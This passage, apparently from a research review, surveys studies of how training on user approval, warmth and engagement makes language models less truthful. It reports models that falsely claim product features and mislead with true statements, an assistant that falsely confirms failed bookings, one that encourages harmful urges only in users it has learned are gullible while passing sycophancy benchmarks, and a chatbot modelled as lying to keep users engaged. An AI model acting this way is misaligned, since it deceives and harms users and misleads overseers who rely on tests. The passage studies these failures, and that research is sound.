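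They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the corrected training may have made the model right more often and also made its remaining errors more persuasive. The programming result is more reliable, though the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In their forum post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

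In a reply included in the post, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the story from the specialised reward model, because people with limited time can't check long sources either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. On either account, the experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade when its reward model isn't given the facts. The two sides disagree about how closely this resembles the way developers train models.

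### A shopping assistant that had the facts

The story model often lacked the information it needed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that had the relevant product information in its prompt, so any false claim about a listed feature contradicted the prompt. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

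Liang and colleagues used 1,200 scenarios in which an online shop's assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The assistant's prompt lists eight features of each product. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and can learn about it only by asking the assistant. Each scenario had three versions. The cheapest product had the feature in the first and lacked it in the second, and in the third the prompt said that the feature was not specified. They focused on the cheapest product because saying that it has the feature is the answer most likely to please.

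The two models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, came from the same group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The ratings used to train them came from a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. Playing the customer, it read conversations with two shops' assistants and chose the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each kind of task. They checked the simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each, and its preference matched the majority every time, though ten scenarios are too few to rule out occasional differences.

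The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the prompt said about the feature | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, both assistants usually gave the answer the customer wanted, even when the prompt contradicted it. False claims were most frequent when the prompt did not specify the feature. In these cases, Llama-3-8B correctly reported that the information was missing 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards.

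The simulated customer could not have caught these errors because it had no access to the feature list. When it rated replies on a five-point scale, its instructions reserved the top score for accurate and helpful service. After training, more than 80% of replies received that score. This is a case of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because the assistant's service looked better than it was.

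#### Comparing claims with beliefs

Training could have produced more false claims by making the models misread the product list. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked each model separately whether the product had the feature, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as an estimate of its belief. They then compared beliefs with claims using what they call the Bullshit Index:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

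Here p is the model's belief, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it told the customer that the product had the feature and 0 if it said otherwise. The correlation r equals

(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √(q(1 − q))

where μ₁ is the average belief when the model claimed the feature, μ₀ is the average belief when it did not, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs and q is the share of positive claims. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated.

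For example, suppose that a model's beliefs about four products are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Products it says have the feature | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|
| The first two | 0.01 |
| The first three | 0.35 |
| The first, second and fourth | 0.51 |
| The last two | 0.01 |

In the last row, the model always says the opposite of what it believes. The index is low because the model's claims still depend on its beliefs, so Liang and colleagues also look at the sign of r to tell sincerity from lying. The index is also fairly low in the second row, even though the model claims a feature that it thinks is probably absent, because its claims still follow the order of its beliefs. If a model always said yes, the correlation would be undefined.

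After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Positive claims increased most where the model's own estimate was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models became less committed to reporting what they believed, but not much more confused about the products. Since the change followed training on satisfaction, this suggests that the errors came from approval-seeking rather than a factuality deficit.

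However, this measure of belief is crude. The model could answer only "yes" or "no", even when the prompt left the feature unspecified and the right answer was that nobody could tell. A model forced to guess might lean towards "yes" without having a settled belief. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability of a single token may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The cases where the prompt said the feature was absent are stronger evidence, because the prompt gave the correct answer and the model often contradicted it.

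#### True statements that mislead

A model can also mislead by paltering, which means making true statements that create a false impression, usually by leaving something out. In one scenario, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Option C has one and costs $302. Option B costs $268, but the prompt does not specify its filter. Before training, the assistant recommended C. Afterwards, it recommended B as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", praised its convenience, and mentioned C only as a more expensive alternative, without saying that C definitely had the filter.

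Liang and colleagues used another language model, o3-mini, to look for paltering and three other kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. They report that in the shopping scenarios, training increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. On their wider benchmark, which covers 100 assistant roles, the increases were much smaller, between 7.9% and 9.9%.

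These counts depend on a difficult judgement. When groups of ten people judged whether replies contained paltering, they barely agreed (Krippendorff's α was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The language model matched the majority on 70% of the replies. It matched on all the replies where at least eight of the ten people agreed, but that subset excludes the borderline cases.

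To estimate the harm, Liang and colleagues scored the purchase that followed each conversation. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of language lowered the score with the other three held constant.

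| Kind of language | Change in score before training | Change in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |

The last two values for empty rhetoric and the later value for weasel words are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Paltering became both more common and more strongly associated with bad purchases. The regression can't establish that paltering caused all of this harm, because both paltering and bad purchases may be more likely when the cheapest product is unsuitable.

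People were dissatisfied too, once they learned the outcome. For *RLHS*, the researchers recruited 200 participants, half of whom talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained on the simulated customer's immediate satisfaction. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 straight after deciding what to buy. After the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65, and 64% of participants regretted their decision. The study had no group using the model as it was before this training, so it doesn't show how much the training added. (The other half used a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome.)

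The shopping experiment tests whether a model reports information it has been given, and provides little evidence about whether training damages knowledge from pretraining. Results on general benchmarks in *RLHS* are mixed. After Llama-3-8B trained only on shopping conversations, its accuracy at spotting invented content fell from 57% to 50% for answers to questions and from 58% to 51% for summaries. Accuracy hardly changed for dialogue, and on a second benchmark the average across four kinds of task fell only from 44% to 43%. Both models were small, and a larger one might respond differently to the same reward.

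### Why the results point both ways

Part of the explanation is what the source of approval could check. Labellers can check a summary against its source, but the simulated shopper had no product list and the reward models in the story experiment had no story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, similar approval training improved accuracy. But raters may not use the facts they have access to, since the evaluators in the story experiment had the text but too little time to read it.

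The measured effect of training also depends on the baseline. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, including text that repeats misconceptions, so training it to act as an assistant could improve its truthfulness a lot. The shopping models already answered as competent assistants and reported most product features correctly, so further training on satisfaction was less able to improve their accuracy and more likely to reduce it. For InstructGPT, whether reinforcement learning appears to have reduced or increased invented content also depends on which baseline is used.

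Studies that use the same benchmark can measure different abilities. Ouyang and colleagues judged answers that models wrote to TruthfulQA questions, whereas Li and colleagues asked models to repeat an option from a list. A model could learn to avoid stating misconceptions in its own answers and still get worse at following the multiple-choice format. The two studies also used different preference data, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

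The mix of questions can even reverse the result for a single model. When the features customers wanted were present, unspecified and absent equally often, Llama-3-8B reported the product information correctly in 70.6% of cases before training and 44.4% afterwards. If every product had the feature, the same training would appear to raise accuracy from 87.5% to 97.8%. Training would look like an improvement whenever more than about 81% of products had the feature, with the rest split evenly between unspecified and absent. A benchmark on which the pleasing answer is nearly always true can therefore show a gain in accuracy even if the model now gives that answer largely regardless of whether it is true.

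## Warmth, engagement and user feedback as training targets

The shopping assistant learned from a simulated customer, and most of the other models discussed so far learned from raters who had no stake in the conversation. Companies that run chat products can instead train on data from their own users, rewarding replies that users rate highly or that keep users talking and bring them back. They can also train a model to sound warm by having it imitate examples, which requires no user feedback.

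People often use "engagement" to cover warmth, user ratings and conversation length, but these training targets can conflict. A user who gets a short, correct answer may give it a thumbs-up and close the app, which raises the rating but shortens the conversation. A muddled answer could keep the same user typing for another ten minutes. Evidence that training on one target harms accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that training on the other two does.

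### Teaching a warm style

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations to be more empathetic, informal and validating without changing their meaning or facts. They checked a sample of 50 rewrites, then trained each model to imitate the full set.

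The researchers tested the models before and after warmth training on 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative), and on 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for model and task. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the relative increase in errors was about 60%.

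The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example in which a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model said that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history", said that many people believe he escaped, and claimed that declassified American documents supported it.

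Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. In some versions the user also suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
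| How much depends on the answer | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The figures come from several regressions, and the one behind the last row puts the gap for plain questions at 6.8 points.)

The abstract gives a larger increase in error rates, 10 to 30 points, but the researchers don't explain in the main text how they arrived at that range. It can't be an average for plain questions, because the table's figures, which are averaged across five models and four question sets, exceed 10 points only when the user expresses sadness or a false belief. The charts split the results by model and condition and show a much wider spread, so the range probably describes the worst-affected combinations. The 7.43-point increase is the better estimate for plain factual questions.

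The warm models scored close to the originals on general knowledge (MMLU) and grade-school mathematics, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A loss of knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the new errors. Agreement with the user can't explain all of them either, because errors also rose on questions where the user had offered no opinion.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Warm replies were also shorter (734 characters on average against 877), but adjusting for length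 reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99. The two sets of rewrites may differ in more than warmth, since a rewriter told to be direct might also state facts more plainly.

Simply instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect, though one model's performance still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a false belief.

This training used no reward model. The models only imitated examples that were supposed to contain the same facts as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly may also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the style from human text also learns the habit. Another possibility is that raters had rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training, which all five models had probably been through, and the new examples brought that tendency out. The experiment cannot distinguish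 between these explanations, but it does show that a developer can make a model less accurate without any flawed reward at that stage of training.

### Rewarding what users rate highly

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

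The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Combining rewards can have this effect even when the new one has a small weight. Suppose the main reward scores a correction one point above agreement, while users' ratings favour agreement by two points. With weights of 80% and 20%, correction still scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 60% and 40%, agreement scores 0.2 points higher, and further optimisation pushes the policy towards agreement.

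The checks before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model based on the users' response. It has since said it will add such tests and treat problems like hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release.

Despite its fame, the episode is limited evidence about truthfulness. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no accuracy figures for either version. Most of the behaviour it described was flattery and emotional validation rather than factual error.

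Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a cleaner test of user ratings in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), changing only the weight of the reward. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's assistant would react to a reply with a heart, as users do for about one message in a thousand. They added this score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, at a weight of 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. In a live trial, heart reactions rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one.

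The tone became more bubbly. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and under strong optimisation the model began ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The helpfulness score fell further as the weight on hearts increased, and the safety score fell in both versions. Han and colleagues warn that the heart score mainly measures positive tone, and advise developers to check factuality separately. Their helpfulness score came from annotators' preferences, so its decline does not show whether the replies became less accurate.

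Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, did test truthfulness. They trained a reward model on Reddit users' up and down votes on comments, then used it to train six pretrained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. TruthfulQA scores fell for all six models when the training prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, but rose for three of them when the prompts came from Reddit. The abstract's statement that factuality fell across all conditions is therefore too strong.

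Agreement with users doesn't seem to explain the decline. After training on ordinary conversations, at least four of the six models scored lower than before on a test of sycophancy. Reddit readers reward humour and a good fit with the discussion, and a witty reply can repeat a misconception without agreeing with anyone in particular. However, these models were small and had not previously been trained as assistants, and Reddit users were voting on other people's comments, not on answers to their own questions.

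### Learning which users can be misled

A model usually knows nothing about the hired rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. When the feedback comes from a product's users instead, the model can infer a lot about the user who will rate its reply from their messages.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the assistant tries to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. These simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the trip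 or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In another scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Williams and colleagues made a small share of these users gullible or dependent on the chatbot and had them reward encouragement to act on the urge, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

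An overall average can miss this. In the earlier example of a mixed reward tilt, agreement rose from 30% to 76% where the tilt was positive and fell to 5% elsewhere. If the tilt is positive for only 2% of users, the overall rate drops to about 7%, which would look like a clear success.

Standard tests missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gullible, there was no difference in scores.

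The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the benchmark scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect and doesn't require a false statement.

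The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward a harmful reply or a false claim of success, but it does show that a model can learn such behaviour even when few users reward it.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. They trained the model to imitate the winning message. In a version called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages for false or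 misleading claims.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against its original version.

| Setting | Model | Gain over the original model | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
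| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most widely quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the relative increase in the fifth row. In absolute terms, about three more posts in a hundred contained false information. Llama's posts became more popular and less false in the same setting. The sales differences are tiny, at three or four extra pitches per thousand, and Qwen's pitches became more misleading but barely more persuasive.

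Many of the errors were small embellishments. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no material, and another raised the death toll in a bombing from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the simulated audience chose between finished messages, so an invented detail carried no penalty if it made the message more appealing.

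El and Zou also asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and they chose the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real readers in the one setting they tested. But choosing the better of two messages is closer to a rating than to continued use, because participants had no opportunity to come back the next day.

### Rewarding continued use

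Some companies have optimised chatbots for how much people use them. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from Chai, an app where people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained reward models on signals such as whether the user replied again or asked for a different response, then used best-of-N sampling to choose the app's replies. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back.

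*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The main reward came from annotators who picked the more engaging reply. The researchers also used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples, but they found data on user behaviour too noisy to rely on more heavily.

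Neither project was designed to measure truthfulness. Irvine and colleagues define four measures of success: conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention. Nie and colleagues list steerability, safety and engagement, and contrast their characters with assistants that users expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. Factual accuracy matters little when a user is talking to a fictional pirate, but people also ask companions about medicines and news. There appears to be no published study that trains a model on real retention data and then measures its factual accuracy.

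*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which analyses 1.17 million answers from three online platforms, gives some indirect evidence of what such a reward would favour. Real engagement was higher for emotional and expressive answers, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. Language models asked to write more engaging answers instead added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. A reward based on real engagement could therefore train a model to show less of the reasoning that readers need to check its answers. The association comes from existing answers, however, and an emotional answer can still be true.

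### Misleading with true statements

In long conversations, a chatbot can lead users to false beliefs without stating anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. The work was prompted by reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

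The user in the model starts out 50% confident in a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round, the user says the claim is true or false, with probabilities that match their current confidence. The bot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. The user assumes the bot picked at random and updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of whichever answer the evidence supports by 1.5.

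An impartial bot picks one of two pieces of evidence at random, so 60% of its reports support the truth. A sycophantic bot that never lies reports whichever piece suits the opinion the user has voiced. If that opinion is false, the bot can support it unless both pieces favour the truth, so it supports the false opinion with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%.

| | Reports supporting the truth when the user voices the truth | Reports supporting the truth when the user voices the falsehood |
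|---|---|---|
| Impartial bot | 60% | 60% |
| Sycophantic bot that states only facts | 84% | 36% |

If the user's confidence in the truth is c, the sycophantic bot's next report supports the truth with probability 0.84c + 0.36(1 − c), which is below one half when c is under about 29%. An unlucky early run of evidence can bring the user's confidence below that level, and later reports then tend to lower it further. Once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12, the odds favour the falsehood by about 130 to 1, and the user is over 99% sure of it. These numbers imply that, in a conversation of unlimited length, about 15% of the sycophantic bot's users eventually become this sure of the falsehood, compared with 0.8% of the impartial bot's users.

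Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Even a bot that selected facts sycophantically in only a tenth of rounds, and was impartial in the rest, produced significantly more false certainty than one that was always impartial. Bots that could also invent evidence did more harm to these trusting simulated users.

Warning users helped but did not fully protect them. The researchers gave some simulated users an accurate account of how a sycophantic bot behaves and let them work out how sycophantic theirs was. Far fewer of these users became certain of the falsehood. However, selecting facts misled them more effectively than inventing facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

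Selecting facts in this way is a form of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, and the bot would get a perfect score on a test that checks each claim separately. Real users have other sources of information, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model does show that making every statement true is not enough to stop a bot from misleading users if training still rewards agreement.

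It is uncertain how often real chatbots behave like this. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found sycophantic responses 50% to 70% of the time across several leading models, but they treat the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Developers have since replaced those models, so it is not a current rate. Such figures also call for caution because Williams and colleagues found that a model can score normally on a sycophancy benchmark and still mislead the users it has learned to recognise.

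### Do misled users leave?

Developers can reply that people who discover an assistant misled them will stop trusting it and stop using it, so a company that optimises for satisfaction over months rather than seconds should end up rewarding accuracy. OpenAI took this position after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, when it promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

Some evidence supports it. In the shopping study, buyers rated the assistant much lower once they learned whether the product met their needs. Users' reactions also helped OpenAI recognise the GPT-4o problem within days, although the same kind of feedback had looked positive in the earlier trial. A user given one of the false booking confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues would presumably discover the error at the airport.

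In each of these cases the user at least notices that something is wrong, but many factual errors never come to light. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded whether they did. Some always checked and others never did, depending more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer they were given. Participants with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one. Warmth may therefore both make errors more common and make users more likely to accept them.

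A user can also have good reason to stay with a chatbot that sometimes lies. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, a theoretical paper still in progress, model an emotional support chatbot that profits whenever the user keeps talking. The user needs support with probability p and is willing to talk only if the probability of needing it is at least x. The chatbot always tells users who need support that they do. It also tells users who are fine that they need support, with probability

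p(1 − x) / ((1 − p)x)

which is the most it can lie before its message stops being worth acting on. If p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, it lies to 43% of the users who are fine and keeps 60% of all users talking, whereas an honest chatbot would keep only the 30% who need support. Users understand this strategy and stay anyway, because on average they do no worse than they would by ignoring the chatbot. They would do better with an honest one, but that gives them a reason to leave only if an honest competitor exists and they can recognise it.

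Scepticism limits the chatbot's lying in this model. If users need to be 80% sure before they will talk, it can lie to only 11% of those who are fine. It also lies less to users who have some independent sense of how they feel. Pahuja and colleagues add that trust could erode over time if users discovered the pattern, a possibility their single-round model leaves out.

Training on long-term satisfaction is difficult. Measuring 30-day retention takes at least 30 days, during which the same users have to keep the same model, and Irvine and colleagues call it a challenging and expensive measure for that reason. Han and colleagues found long-term signals harder to predict from individual replies, and chose heart reactions partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of heart reactions on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active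 in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a product may both leave hearts and return. But it is not evidence that retention would correct the faults of short-term ratings, and if the two favour the same replies, switching to retention would change little.

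## Factual errors that arise without any reward for approval

A chat model can give a wrong answer even if it was never rewarded for pleasing people. If its training text never mentioned which ocean the Java Trench is in, it can only guess. Training that marks answers against a key can encourage guessing as much as a rater who likes confident replies can. Some errors that seem to come from rewarding approval would therefore occur anyway.

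### Why fitting text produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to pretraining, and prove that a model fitted well to text will make them even if every sentence in the text is true.

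A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that copies sentences from error-free training text, so the proof can't show that all models make errors. But both models fit the general distribution of text poorly, and pretraining optimises for that fit.

Kalai and colleagues link writing to an easier task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

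rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model's own statements clear the threshold and how often real ones do.

Birthdays show why this holds. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose that 30% of the birthday statements in real text concern people whose right date the model cannot distinguish from the wrong ones, so it gives every date a low probability. It then rejects 30% of the true items, which is 15% of the whole test. A calibrated model must still produce low-probability statements about 30% of the time, as real text does. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because wrong dates vastly outnumber right ones. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 29.7%.

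Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could predict its training text better just by scaling the probabilities of all its high-probability statements up or down together.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model never saw by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a large sample consists of items seen only once, the chance that the next item is new is also about 20%. A model can only guess a birthday it has never seen, so if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not fall on the birthdays it saw once, which it may remember.

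For arbitrary facts like these, the full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, N is the number of training examples and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds s, so the bound cannot be raised much when N is large.

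Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how false statements relate to miscalibration and to the share of facts seen only once in training. They used very simple models that predict each word from the one before, trained them on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied how often each fact was repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the error rate could stay below the share of one-off facts. In further experiments, which included fine-tuned language models, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about those facts and cut false statements by up to 40%. Poorer calibration can therefore accompany greater truthfulness, so GPT-4's loss of calibration in later training need not mean that it became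 less truthful.

The theory assumes idealised training data. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2024 framework it builds on counts as a fact anything the source of documents could contain, true or not. The newer version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text repeats many misconceptions, and a model can learn them however often they appear. Kalai and colleagues accept that later training, including RLHF, reduces errors of this kind, which fits InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA.

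One-off facts don't explain every invention either, since models are notorious for making up references even though publications are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. More reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from a model's training data, but it can fix a counting error. DeepSeek-V3 said that there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found one.

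### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Errors are unavoidable only for a model that stays calibrated to its training text. After the model has learned from that text, developers could in principle train it to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so abstaining is better. In general, if an error loses L points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

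Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors scores 5 or 6, so an invented answer can score higher than an honest refusal.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how much scoring by accuracy alone can affect a ranking. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it declined to answer 63.2% and was wrong on 20.8%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model. When the researchers told both models that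 there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini had the same knowledge in both conditions, and its error rate more than tripled because it stopped abstaining.

Another test used a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With the safeguard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 9% of questions incorrectly instead of 28%, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would reject the safeguard.

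This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it caused the guessing, because the researchers did not observe a developer choosing a less honest model for its score. Training experiments that changed the reward can help test that causal link.

### Learning to guess from unfamiliar examples

Fine-tuning on example answers can teach a model to guess before any reward is involved. If a contractor's correct answer contains a fact the model never learned, the model cannot work out the answer from the question, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) call this a "blind guess" in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, and propose that models fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

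They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and in another, half were B and half were C. They trained a model on each set, and both models usually answered familiar test questions correctly. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers shifted towards an even spread over the four letters, while the second's shifted towards B and C regardless of the right answer.

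A model trained on trivia questions, with the answers to unfamiliar examples replaced by "I don't know", learned to say so mainly on unfamiliar questions. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to random examples instead, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Training therefore needs to pair "I don't know" with gaps in the model's own knowledge. Human-written answers don't usually do this, because the writer knows things that the model doesn't.

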